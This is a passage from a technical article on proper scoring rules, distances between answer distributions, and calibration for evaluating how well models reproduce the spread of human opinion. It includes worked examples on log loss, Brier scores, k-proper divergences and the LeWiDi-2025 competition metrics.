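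Log loss depends only on the probability a report gave to the option the respondent chose, while the Brier score also depends on how the report divided the rest. If a respondent chooses the first option, the reports (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a log loss of 0.693. Their Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.375, because squaring penalizes one large error more than two small ones with the same total. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability given to what happened should count, and proved that under certain regularity conditions every proper score with this property is essentially log loss. Gneiting and Raftery call the principle debatable, since atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that give credit for near misses.

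Neither log loss nor the Brier score gives credit for putting probability on options close to the answer. If a respondent calls education spending "a top priority", a report with all its probability on "an important, but not a top priority" gets the same Brier score as one with all its probability on "should not be done". The *ranked probability score* does give this credit when the options are ordered. It splits the scale between each pair of neighboring options, compares the reported probability that the answer falls below the split with whether it did, and adds up the squared errors. If there are three options and the answer is at one end, the penalty is 1 for putting all the probability on the middle option and 2 for putting it all on the far end. Reporting the true spread is still the only way to get the best expected score.

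### Zeros, smoothing and clipping

An infinite loss is a practical problem because zeros easily arise by chance. An evaluator might estimate a model's report by drawing ten answers and counting them. Even if the model has exactly the true spread of the running example, the ten answers will miss at least one of the three options 22% of the time. The estimated report then contains a zero, which makes its expected log loss infinite.

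The usual remedies are *smoothing*, which mixes the report with a little of the uniform distribution, and *clipping*, which replaces any probability below some small number ε with ε. Smoothing with 3% of the uniform distribution turns (1, 0, 0) into (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the nearly collapsed report, and its log loss falls from infinity to 2.083. If the evaluator mixes in less, the loss is higher: 3.11 when the two minority options get 0.001 each, and 6.22 when they get one in a million each. Each tenfold reduction in their probabilities adds about 1.04. The log loss of a model that always gives a single answer therefore depends mainly on a number the evaluator chose, and two such losses aren't comparable unless the evaluators handled zeros the same way.

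If a model already reports the true spread, smoothing its report by mixing in 3% of the uniform distribution raises its expected log loss by only about 0.0001. The optimal report before smoothing is slightly sharper than the truth, at about (0.557, 0.299, 0.144), because smoothing turns it into the true spread of (0.55, 0.30, 0.15).

Clipping prevents infinite losses, but it distorts the incentive more if the evaluator doesn't rescale the probabilities. With ε = 0.01, a report that gives an option probability 0 is scored as if it gave 0.01, and can use the freed probability on other options. Suppose an option has a true share of 2%. Dropping it from the report adds 0.02 × ln 2, or 0.014, to the expected loss through the people who choose it. Sharing its 2% among the other options subtracts 0.98 × ln(1/0.98), or 0.020, through everyone else. The best report therefore leaves the option out.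 The same is true of any single option whose share is less than about 2.7 times ε.

### Where strictly proper scores come from

Log loss and the Brier score are two of infinitely many strictly proper rules. Gneiting and Raftery give a rigorous version of a result by McCarthy and the statistician Leonard Savage that describes all of them, apart from some that allow infinite scores in unusual places. A scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when it can be derived from a strictly convex function, meaning one whose graph bends upward everywhere and has no straight stretches. They treat scores as rewards, so the function gives the highest expected reward for each p. With losses, the graph turns upside down and becomes the floor, H(p), which bends downward everywhere. The rule that belongs to it is

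S(q, i) = H(q) + H_i(q) − Σ_k q_k · H_k(q),

where H_k is the slope of H as option k's probability changes. Putting in H(q) = 1 − Σ q_k² gives the Brier score, and putting in the entropy gives log loss.

If a share p of people find a text offensive and the rest don't, the lowest expected Brier score a prediction can get is 2p(1 − p). Plotted against p, this is an arch that rises from 0 at p = 0 to 0.5 at p = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at p = 1. If 30% of people find the text offensive, the lowest expected score is 0.42.

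A report of 10% corresponds to the straight line that just touches the arch above 0.10. At the right edge, where everyone finds the text offensive, the line has a height of 1.62, which is the loss when a respondent says "offensive". At the left edge its height is 0.02, the loss when a respondent says "not offensive". The expected loss mixes these two losses in the proportions p and 1 − p, so it is the height of the line above p. Above 0.30, the height of the line is 0.50 and that of the arch is 0.42. The gap of 0.08 is the score divergence.

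Because the arch curves downward everywhere, each tangent line touches it at one point and lies above it everywhere else. Only the tangent drawn at 0.30 reaches the arch there, and drawing that tangent means reporting 30%. Any other arch without straight stretches also yields a strictly proper rule. Top-answer accuracy, written as a loss, has a floor shaped like a tent, with two straight sides that meet at one half. A tangent to one side touches the whole side, so every report on the correct side of one half scores equally well.

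### Scores as averages over decisions

The more sharply the arch bends at a point, the larger the penalty for a slightly wrong report there. Schervish's *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) connects this penalty to the decisions people might base on a report.

For the moderator described earlier, wrongly leaving up a comment is four times as bad as wrongly removing one. If a share p of readers find a comment offensive, leaving it up has an expected harm of 4p and removing it has an expected harm of 1 − p. Removal is better when 4p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 20%. In general, the threshold for acting is the harm of acting needlessly divided by the sum of the harms of the two possible mistakes, which for the moderator is 1/(1 + 4). *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives a similar example, in which someone should take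 an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%.

If the penalties for the two errors are scaled to add up to 1, a threshold of c means a penalty of c for acting needlessly and 1 − c for failing to act when needed. For the moderator, these penalties are 0.2 and 0.8. When 30% of readers find the text offensive, removing it has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and leaving it up has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. Leaving it up is the wrong decision, and it adds 0.10 to the expected penalty, which is the distance between the true share (0.3) and the threshold (0.2). The same holds for any true share p, since p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c.

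A report q leads to the wrong decision only if the threshold lies between q and p. If a model reports 10% when the truth is 30%, it misleads moderators with thresholds from 10% to 30% and nobody else. To summarize the harm in one number, give each threshold a weight w(c) and add up the extra costs:

extra loss = ∫ |p − c| · w(c) dc, taken over the thresholds between q and p.

With a constant weight, the integral is proportional to (p − q)², the score divergence of the Brier score. With w(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), it is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Schervish's theorem shows that, apart from some irregular cases, every proper score for two options is a weighted sum over thresholds of this kind. The score is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation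 and Classification*, put the same result in terms of classification, where every proper score is a mixture of error rates that differ in how heavily they penalize each kind of error. Ordinary accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold of one half, where both kinds of error are equally bad.

Log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 than to those in the middle. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) explains that log loss spreads its weight evenly over log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), instead of over probabilities, and so emphasizes rare decisions with serious consequences. The thresholds between 1% and 10% count more than six times as much as those between 40% and 49%, although both ranges are 9 percentage points wide.

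Five reports about the offensive text illustrate how the scores can differ from what this moderator needs:

| Reported share | Moderator's decision | Moderator's expected cost | Majority label | Brier score above the floor | Log loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | leave up | 0.24 | correct | 0.157 | 0.577 |
| 10% | leave up | 0.24 | correct | 0.080 | 0.154 |
| 30% (true) | remove | 0.14 | correct | 0 | 0 |
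| 45% | remove | 0.14 | correct | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| 60% | remove | 0.14 | wrong | 0.180 | 0.184 |

The first four reports have the same accuracy, but two of them lead the moderator to the wrong decision. The fifth gets the majority label wrong but leads to the right decision, because 60% and the true share are both above 20%. For this moderator, accuracy uses the wrong threshold, 50% instead of 20%.

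The strictly proper scores rate the true share as the best report, but they also rank 10% above 60%, although only 60% would help this moderator. They do so because they average over many possible decisions, and a report of 60% would mislead everyone whose threshold is between 30% and 60%. A strictly proper score guarantees that the truth is at least as good as any other report for every threshold, but not that the better-scoring of two wrong reports is better for a particular person.

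Levinstein suggests weighting each decision by its likelihood and its stakes. The Brier score suits someone for whom all thresholds are equally likely and have equal stakes, such as a person who will be offered a bet at a price drawn at random. Log loss suits someone whose important decisions depend on small probabilities, but even for them it can give too much weight to differences between tiny probabilities. A homeowner who puts the risk of a fire at 1% will buy more insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, but would do the same thing at one in a million as at one in ten million. For decisions that depend mostly on whether something is more likely than not, Levinstein recommends the *spherical score*, another strictly proper rule, which gives the most weight to thresholds near one half.

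If the threshold is known in advance, Buja and colleagues recommend "tailoring", or building a proper score whose weights are concentrated around it. A score for the moderator would put most of its weight near 20%. They expect tailoring to help simple models more than flexible ones, because a simple model can't fit the probabilities well everywhere. *Cost-Sensitive Classification with Cost Uncertainty* starts from uncertainty about the costs instead, and derives log loss, squared error and the error rate from special cases of a single family of beliefs about those costs. An evaluator who doesn't know what decisions a model's reports will inform has no single threshold to tailor a score to, which is a reason to use a rule that gives some weight to every threshold.

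## Distances between answer distributions, and what goes wrong with few respondents

Log loss and the Brier score compare a report with one person's answer at a time. Many evaluators instead turn people's answers into percentages and measure how far the model's percentages are from them. This works as a check on whether the model matches the spread of opinion if the answers cover the whole population, but in practice they come from a sample. When the sample is a handful of people, several popular distances are smallest for a report with less spread than the population has.

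### Four distances

*Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|.

(Here i stands for an option, because k will stand for the number of respondents.) The total variation distance is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. Turning the uniform report into the running example's true spread, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), requires moving 0.183 from the third option and 0.033 from the second to the first, or 0.217 in all. The *Manhattan distance* omits the factor of one half, so it is twice as large.

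Total variation ignores how far the probability moves. For ordered options, the *Wasserstein distance*, or earth mover's distance, takes this into account. Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, describe it as the least "work" needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels. Moving 0.183 by two steps and 0.033 by one step gives 0.40. There is a shortcut for computing it. Write P_j and Q_j for the shares that p and q give to the first j options together. Then

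W(p, q) = Σ |P_j − Q_j|,

with one term for each gap between neighboring options.

The other two distances use logarithms. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), which is infinite if a report rules out an answer that some people give. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint, m = ½(p + q):

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m).

It can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693. The four reports are at these distances from the true spread:

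| Report | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | KL(p‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.189 | infinite |
| Nearly all on the first option | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.153 | 1.109 |
| Uniform | 0.217 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 0.124 |
| The true spread | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four distances are zero only when q = p, and all are smaller for the uniform report than for the two that concentrate on the majority label. An evaluator who knew p exactly could use any of them without rewarding a model for misreporting.

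The order of the arguments matters for KL. With the human distribution first, the report that puts all probability on the first option has infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to answers that 45% of people choose. With the report first, the divergence is only ln(1/0.55) = 0.598, because the sum covers only options to which the model gives some probability. This order therefore barely penalizes a model for leaving out minority answers.

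### One respondent

Now suppose that the evaluator has only one person's answer and treats it as a distribution with everything on the chosen option. If the person chose option i, the total variation distance from a report q is 1 − q_i. Averaged over the population, it is

1 − Σ p_i · q_i,

which is the linear score again, written as a loss. The pure majority label therefore wins, with an expected distance of 0.45 in the running example against 0.585 for the true spread.

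The average distance from a report to individual people's answers is therefore not the same as the distance from the report to the population's distribution, p. Many such answers average to p, but a report equal to p can still be far from every one of them.

The *Euclidean distance* is the square root of the sum of squared differences. Against a single respondent, it is also smallest for the pure majority label in the running example, at 0.636 compared with 0.738 for the true spread. Without the square root, the same sum is the Brier score, which is strictly proper. An evaluator can safely take one square root after averaging over all respondents and questions, because that doesn't change which model comes first, but taking it separately for each question does change the incentive.

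### A few respondents and the median

Evaluators often rely on very few respondents. Kohli (2026) notes in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* that most language datasets have three to five judgments per item.

For a yes/no question, if v is the share of k respondents who say "yes" and q is the share the model reports, the total variation distance is |q − v|. A small increase in q raises the distance when v is below q and lowers it when v is above q. The two effects balance when v is as likely to fall below q as above it, so the best report is the median of the sample share, while the true share is its mean.

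With three respondents, v can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the best report is always one of these four numbers. It is 0 whenever at least half of all samples contain no "yes" at all. That happens with probability (1 − p)³, which is at least one half if p is below 20.6%. In general, the best report for a minority view is zero if its share is below 1 − (1/2)^(1/k):

| Respondents per question | Minority shares best reported as zero |
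|---|---|
| 1 | below 50% |
| 3 | below 20.6% |
| 4 | below 15.9% |
| 5 | below 12.9% |
| 10 | below 6.7% |
| 100 | below 0.7% |

Suppose 10% of people find a comment offensive and three people judge it. A report of 0% has an expected distance of 0.100 from the judges' answers, while the true report of 10% has 0.146. The true report therefore looks almost 50% farther from human opinion than one that omits the minority. With five judges the gap narrows to 0.100 against 0.118, and with ten the true report is best. The advantage of reporting 0% is also tiny when the minority is close to the size at which that advantage disappears. For a 20% minority and three judges, the two distances are 0.200 and 0.205.

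Larger shares are in effect rounded. With three respondents, every true share between 20.6% and 50% is best reported as one third. With five, shares from 12.9% to 31.4% are best reported as 20%, and shares from there to 50% as 40%. The distance therefore sometimes rewards overstating a minority's share, but small minorities are always understated.

The running example has three options, and the expected total variation distances are as follows:

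| Report | One respondent | Three respondents | Five respondents | p known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Nearly all on the first option | 0.456 | 0.443 | 0.437 | 0.430 |
| Uniform | 0.667 | 0.349 | 0.325 | 0.217 |
| The true spread | 0.585 | 0.318 | 0.244 | 0 |
| The best possible report | 0.450 | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0 |

With three respondents, the true spread scores much better than the majority label alone, but worse than (2/3, 1/3, 0), which leaves out the 15% of people who chose the third option. With five respondents, the best report is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which treats the second and third options as equally popular although one has twice as many supporters as the other. Going from one respondent to three therefore removes most of the reward for opinion collapse on a question like this one, but a model can still score better by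 ignoring small groups.

### Ordered scales and other distances

The Wasserstein distance has the same flaw. For each gap between neighboring options, it takes the absolute error in predicting whether a person's answer lies below the gap, then adds up these errors. A model scored against single answers therefore does best by putting all its probability on the median answer.

On the question about the average family's standard of living (44% worse, 35% no change, 20% better), the most common answer is "get worse", but the median answer is "no change". With the shares scaled to add up to 100%, a report that everyone expects no change has an expected Wasserstein distance of 0.65 from a random respondent. The expected distance is 0.76 for a report that everyone expects things to get worse, and 0.82 for a report of the true spread. The "no change" report scores best because its distance is smallest,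 even though almost two-thirds of the population expect something else.

Brehmer and Gneiting analyze a family of such scores, in which the absolute difference at each gap is raised to some power. When reports are scored against single answers, the best report for powers of 1 or less puts all the probability on the median answer. For larger powers, they give a formula for the best report. If 30% of people say "yes" to a yes/no question, the best report puts "yes" at 16% for a power of 1.5, 30% for a power of 2 and 40% for a power of 3. The best report overstates the majority for powers below 2, understates it for powers above 2, and matches the true spread only when the power is 2.

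The Jensen–Shannon divergence behaves like one of the lower powers. When scored against single answers, a model does best by reporting a true share of 30% as about 18%, and a true share of 10% as about 0.2%. The divergence's main practical advantage over KL is that it stays finite when a report leaves out an answer, but this also means that a model loses little by reporting a share near zero for an answer that one in ten people give.

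### Distances that work for any number of respondents

The general theory comes from climate science. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) compares the distribution of temperatures in a simulation with the distribution on record. Its case study ranks 15 climate models using the hottest day of each year in Europe from 1961 to 1990, which gives only thirty observations at each location. A question with a few annotators poses the same problem, because the evaluator has to judge a claim about a distribution from a small sample.

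They call a distance d *k-proper* if its expected value against k observations is lowest when the forecast is the true distribution:

E d(p, v) ≤ E d(q, v) for every p and q,

where v is the distribution of k observations drawn from p. A distance that is 1-proper is simply a proper scoring rule. A distance is *asymptotically proper* if the inequality holds in the limit of very many observations. This is a much weaker demand, and total variation, Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon all meet it. The trouble, as Thorarinsdottir and colleagues point out, is that it is difficult to tell whether a given number of observations is large enough for the limit to be relevant. They recommend ranking models by a distance that is k-proper.

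Their central theorem is that every score divergence is k-proper for every k. The proof is short. The score divergence between a report q and the sample v is

d(q, v) = S(q; v) − H(v),

where S(q; v) is the report's average loss on the k answers and H(v) is the lowest average loss that any report could have had on them. Each answer comes from the population, so the expected value of the first term is S(q; p), the ordinary expected loss. The second term varies from sample to sample but does not contain q. Whatever report minimizes S(q; p) therefore also minimizes the expected distance, and for a proper score the true distribution does so. The respondents don't even have to answer independently of one another, as long as each one's answer follows p.

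Total variation can't be split in this way because the absolute value depends on q and v jointly. Sampling noise therefore affects some reports more than others.

For continuous quantities, they test the *area validation metric*, which is the area between two cumulative curves and equals the Wasserstein distance. Suppose every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the evaluator has one observation. A forecast that the value will be exactly 1/2 has an expected distance of 1/4, while the true forecast has 1/3, so the false forecast scores better. In simulations with more observations, they compare the true forecast with one that allows only as many evenly spaced values as there are observations. The true forecast scores worse at every sample size up to 25. The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance*, the largest vertical gap between the two curves, has the same problem. With one observation, its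 expected value is 1/2 for a false forecast and 3/4 for the true one, and the true forecast also scores worse in simulations with up to five observations.

The *Hellinger distance*, which compares the square roots of probabilities, can also score a wrong forecast better than the true one. A climate scientist had proposed it for this purpose. When the true share is 25%, a forecast of 10% has a lower expected distance than a forecast of 25% with 1, 2, 5, 6 or 10 observations.

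KL passes the test only if the observations come first, as in KL(v‖q), which is the score divergence of log loss. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula with the forecast first, and the theorem does not hold for that order. In the printed order, the divergence is infinite whenever the sample misses an option to which the forecast gives some probability. Since a small sample can be unanimous in either direction, the expected divergence is infinite for every forecast, including the true one.

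### The LeWiDi-2025 competition

The choice of distance had consequences for LeWiDi-2025, the competition in predicting human disagreement. Its two earlier editions scored predicted distributions with *cross-entropy*, which is the average log loss over an item's annotators. Leonardelli and colleagues replaced it with the Manhattan distance for datasets with unordered labels and the Wasserstein distance for those with rating scales. The number of annotators was small throughout:

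| Dataset | Judgment | Annotators per item | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | Wasserstein |
| Irony | yes or no | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Manhattan |
| Paraphrase | −5 to 5 | 4 | Wasserstein |
| Inference | one or more of three labels | 1 to 6, about 4 on average | Manhattan |

Cross-entropy is k-proper because it differs from KL(v‖q) only by a term that doesn't contain the report, but the new distances are not k-proper. For an ironic reply with five annotators, a system scores best by reporting zero for any minority view held by fewer than 12.9% of people. In the inference data, annotators could choose several labels, so the organizers score each label as a separate yes/no question. With four annotators, the threshold for each label is 15.9%. The same threshold applies to the paraphrase ratings, so if fewer than 15.9% of people would rate a pair of questions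 above some point on the scale, the best report puts no probability above that point.

The organizers base the change on a 2024 study, *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, in which Giulia Rizzi and others found that cross-entropy has several counterintuitive properties and that the Manhattan and Euclidean distances suit yes/no labels better. The researchers also warned that none of the measures they examined compares systems fairly when there are more than two labels.

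The complaint about cross-entropy has merit. Like any log loss, it isn't zero when a prediction perfectly matches divided answers. A system that correctly predicts an even split scores 0.693, which is worse than the 0.288 for a system that gives a unanimous answer only 75%. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit. Bazaid and Zubiaga asked language models how many of three annotators would call a comment sexist. They avoid cross-entropy because an answer of "none" or "all" gives some labels a probability of exactly zero, so the score depends on how the evaluator clips those zeros. They prefer the Manhattan distance because it is simply twice the error in the share of sexist votes.

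These arguments support a score that is zero for a perfect match, has an upper limit and can handle zero probabilities. They don't favor absolute differences over squared ones, because both have all three properties. The evaluator can also fix the first problem by subtracting the entropy of the annotators' answers from the cross-entropy, which gives KL divergence. On yes/no questions, Euclidean distance is proportional to total variation, so its best report is also the median.

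The organizers could defend their choice by saying they wanted predictions about these particular annotators, not a wider population. The same four people labelled every item in the paraphrase data, so their votes could count as the whole truth instead of a sample. But a system still doesn't know in advance how they will vote. Under an absolute distance, it does best by reporting the median of the vote shares it considers possible, and under a squared distance by reporting their mean.

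In Bazaid and Zubiaga's Egyptian Arabic data, for example, the three annotators unanimously judged 50.4% of comments not sexist, so the median share of sexist votes is zero. Suppose a system can't tell the comments apart and so makes the same prediction for all of them. Its Manhattan distance is about 0.70 if it predicts no sexist votes, and about 0.71 if it predicts 35%, the actual overall share. The difference is small, but it favors the prediction of no sexist votes. Because the median is the constant prediction that minimizes Manhattan distance, Bazaid and Zubiaga use it as their baseline for that measure.

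It is unclear whether the new distances changed the outcome of the competition. Leonardelli and colleagues call them "intuitive and robust" but say that how to evaluate rating scales needs more thought. One team, PromotionGo, trained its system directly on absolute errors to match the Manhattan distance, and tied for first place on irony. It also enlarged the training data and averaged several models, so its success can't be attributed to the choice of loss alone. Ruiz and colleagues found that a language model's scores did not improve when they mixed its predictions with the uniform distribution, but did improve when they averaged ten of its predictions. Averaging reduced the Wasserstein distance on their training data from 1.00 to 0.91 for sarcasm and from 1.96 to 1.78 for paraphrases. A distance that penalizes spread could help explain why mixing didn't improve the scores. Another possible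 reason is that mixing adds the same doubt to every item, whereas averaging adds doubt mainly where the predictions disagree.

A large part of every team's distance was probably unavoidable. On irony, the best team scored 0.422 and the organizers' baseline, which gave every item the same typical distribution, scored 0.518. If 30% of people find a reply ironic but only five people judge it, even a report of exactly 30% has an expected Manhattan distance of 0.346 from their answers.

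### Squared distance and the ranked probability score

The simplest k-proper replacement for total variation is the *squared distance*, Σ (q_i − v_i)², the score divergence of the Brier score. It can't exceed 2 and it needs no special treatment of zeros. If the respondents answer independently, its expected value against k of them is

Σ (q_i − p_i)² + (1 − Σ p_i²)/k.

The first term is the squared distance to the true distribution. The second is a *sampling floor*, the distance that even a perfect report would have on average, and it is the same for every report. With three respondents, the floor in the running example is 0.585/3 = 0.195. The true spread scores 0.195, the report (2/3, 1/3, 0) scores 0.232, and the pure majority label scores 0.510. The report that was best under total variation now scores worse than the true spread.

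Kohli measures the squared distance against the judgments of 100 annotators per item, and *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) lists it as a "soft Brier score" next to the Manhattan distance. When a paper reports both distances, readers can check whether the same model is closest to people on both. If it isn't, and there are few annotators, the squared distance is more reliable.

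For ordered options, the equivalent is the score divergence of the ranked probability score:

Σ (P_j − Q_j)²,

with one term for each gap between neighboring options. It is the Wasserstein formula with squares in place of absolute values, and it is k-proper as well. On the standard-of-living question, the expected ranked probability score against a random respondent is 0.65 for "everyone expects no change", 0.76 for "everyone expects it to get worse" and 0.41 for the true spread. The two extreme reports score the same as they did with the Wasserstein distance, because squaring leaves errors of 0 and 1 unchanged. The true spread moves from last place to first because all of its errors are fractions, which become smaller when squared.

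For continuous quantities, this becomes the *integrated quadratic distance*, the squared gap between two cumulative curves added up over all thresholds. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend it for quantities such as temperature. It is also called the Cramér distance, and it solves a problem in training programs to imitate data from small random batches. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues, 2017) shows that if such a program minimizes the Wasserstein distance to each batch, its average adjustment does not point toward the distribution of the data as a whole. The cause is the same as with a few annotators, because the expected Wasserstein distance to a sample is smallest at the wrong distribution. Minimizing the Cramér distance instead makes the average adjustment point toward the full distribution.

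A squared distance of 0.01 is harder to understand than "the model's percentages are off by 12 points in total." An evaluator can rank models by squared distance and also state the total variation distance for readers, as long as the total variation distance isn't used to decide the ranking. Like the Brier score, squared distances also barely penalize a report for omitting a 1% minority, so an evaluator who cares about such minorities may prefer KL with the human distribution first.

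### Why large surveys are hardly affected

All these distortions shrink as the number of respondents grows. The median number of "yes" votes in a random sample is always within ln 2 (about 0.7) of the expected number. With k respondents, the report that minimizes total variation on a yes/no question is therefore within 0.7/k of the true share. This bound is 23 percentage points for three respondents, 14 for five and 0.7 for a hundred.

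For the 2018 survey of 2,524 Americans, the bound is about 0.03 points. Uneven sampling and weighting make the survey only as precise as a simple random sample of about 1,540 people, but the bound is still below 0.05 points. Misreporting a minority of 4% would barely improve a model's score. Total variation and Wasserstein distances are therefore sound choices for comparing models with national surveys. SimBench, a benchmark of how well models simulate groups of people, also uses total variation.

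The same problem arises when evaluators divide a large survey into small groups. A survey of 2,500 people may include only 20 who share a particular combination of age, education, religion and party. Besides creating the wrong incentive, this makes distances hard to compare, because they depend on group size. In the running example, a perfect report has an expected total variation distance of about 0.12 from 20 respondents and 0.012 from 2,000. A model could therefore appear ten times worse on small groups than on large ones even if it described all of them perfectly.

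*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) deals with this by comparing each total variation distance with a noise floor, the expected distance between a perfect simulator and a group of that size. The paper computes the floor from a formula, then checks it by randomly splitting each group of at least 40 people into two halves and measuring the distance between them. This distance is about twice the floor, because both halves are noisy and each contains only half the people.

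Disagreement among humans can also serve as a yardstick. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), a combination of language models labeled speeches, and the total variation distance between their labels and the human labels was 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the human labels were split into two sets, the distance between the sets was only slightly less, at 0.45. With broader categories, the models' distance was 0.32 and the humans' was 0.19, which leaves much more room for improvement. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used the same idea for climate models. They compared each model's distance from the temperature records with the distance between two reconstructions of those records, and found that three of the 15 models did about as well as could be hoped.

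Subtracting a noise floor makes the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't make total variation k-proper, because it lowers every score by the same amount and so can't change their order. In the running example with three respondents, the floor is 0.318. After subtraction, the true spread scores 0, as it should, but the report that leaves out the third option scores −0.03 and still ranks ahead of it.

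With squared distance, an evaluator who doesn't know p can estimate the floor from the respondents' own disagreement, as (1 − Σ v_i²)/(k − 1), and subtract it. If there are at least two respondents, the corrected distance has an expected value of exactly Σ (q_i − p_i)², the squared distance to the true distribution. For a single question, the corrected distance can be far off, and even negative. If two of three people say "yes" and a model reports 2/3, the squared distance is 0 and the corrected distance is −0.22. These errors largely cancel when averaged over hundreds of questions.

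Whether to add more questions or more respondents per question then depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. A k-proper distance can rank models with only a few respondents per question, given enough questions. Other measurements need more respondents per question. Kohli trained classifiers on the judgments of 3 to 100 annotators per item. About ten annotators were enough to get 87–95% of the improvement in KL achieved with a hundred. But the classifiers needed between 20 and 50 to do about as well as they could at identifying the items on which people disagree, because that depends on the shares of the smaller groups.

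## Calibration, and two different reasons for a spread-out answer

A model's probabilities can match human answers on average without showing which questions divide people. Forecasters usually check probabilities by testing their *calibration*. Lindgren gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on 70% of those days and the same holds for every other percentage the forecaster uses. To test a model on survey questions, an evaluator gathers all the questions on which the model gave "yes" a 70% probability and draws one respondent for each. If the model is calibrated, about 70% of those respondents say "yes".

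Suppose a test consists of yes/no questions, and 90% of people say "yes" to each question in one half and 10% do in the other half. A model that reports 50/50 on every question is calibrated, because half of all responses are "yes". Its expected Brier score is 0.50. A collapsed model that always puts all its probability on the majority label isn't calibrated, since it reports 100% where the true share is 90%, but its expected score is only 0.20. Reporting the true spread on each question gives 0.18. Under log loss, the collapsed model's expected loss is infinite, but reporting 98% for the majority label scores 0.41, compared with 0.69 for 50/50 and 0.33 for the true spread.

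The collapsed model beats the 50/50 report here because the majorities are larger than 75%, the point above which collapsing gives a better Brier score than reporting 50/50. A model that reports 10% "yes" on the first kind of question and 90% on the second has exactly as much spread as the population, but it has the two kinds reversed, so its Brier score is 1.46, worse than both.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses the term "global balance" for an even weaker check, which requires only that the average report equal the average answer. All four models pass it because each gives "yes" an average probability of 50% over the whole test.

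### Splitting a score into its parts

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that every strictly proper score separates calibration from information. To derive the result, sort the questions into groups on which the model gave the same report q. Let c be the distribution of answers within a group and p̄ the distribution over the whole test. The average loss in a group is H(c) + d(q, c), where H is the lowest expected loss that any report could have and d is the score divergence. The average of H(c) over the groups is in turn H(p̄) minus the average of d(p̄, c). Therefore

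average loss = H(p̄) − average of d(p̄, c) + average of d(q, c).

The first term is the *uncertainty*, the loss of a model that reports the overall distribution every time. The second is the *resolution*, which measures how well the model's reports separate questions with different answers. The third is the calibration error, which Bröcker calls the reliability term. For the Brier score, the four models compare as follows:

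| Report | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 everywhere | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| All on the majority label | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| The true spread | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.18 |
| The true spreads, swapped | 0.50 | 0.32 | 1.28 | 1.46 |

The loss is the uncertainty minus the resolution plus the calibration error. Of the uncertainty of 0.50, a model can remove 0.32 by telling the two kinds of question apart. The other 0.18 is irreducible for a model that sees only the question, because people disagree within each kind. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use the same pair of questions to show that perfect calibration can hide a large loss of information. They call the part that a model fails to remove the *grouping* term, since it comes from treating different questions alike. (They give it as 0.16 because they count only the gap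 for "yes".)

The distinction matters when repairing a model. *Recalibration* replaces each probability the model reports with the frequency observed when it gave that report. This turns the collapsed model's 100% into 90% and its 0% into 10%, which is the true spread. It even repairs the swapped model. But it leaves the 50/50 model unchanged, because that model reports 50% for every question and 50% is already the observed frequency. A collapsed model can therefore be much closer to a good description of opinion than a calibrated one.

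Gneiting and Raftery cite the principle that a forecaster should maximize sharpness subject to calibration, where *sharpness* is how concentrated the reports are. Calibration limits how sharp the reports can be, so the principle doesn't favor opinion collapse. With no information about individual respondents, a calibrated model's average H can't be lower than the population's own, here 0.18, so the sharpest calibrated report is the true spread.

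### Calibration error against majority labels

Evaluators usually measure calibration with the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. They sort the questions into bins by the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its top answer. In each bin, they find the gap between the average confidence and the accuracy. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each bin.

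Calibration scores are misleading when the evaluator judges accuracy against the majority label. In the running example, a model that reports the true spread gives its top answer a probability of 0.55. That answer is also the majority label, so the evaluator always counts it as correct. Over many such questions, the model has 55% confidence and 100% accuracy, so it looks badly underconfident. A model that puts all its probability on the majority label has an ECE of zero.

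A model that always reports the true spread has an accuracy of 1 in every bin, so its ECE is 1 minus the average share of the most popular answer. That average share is also the ceiling on respondent agreement. On the three survey questions with a ceiling of 45%, a model that described American opinion perfectly would have an ECE of 0.55.

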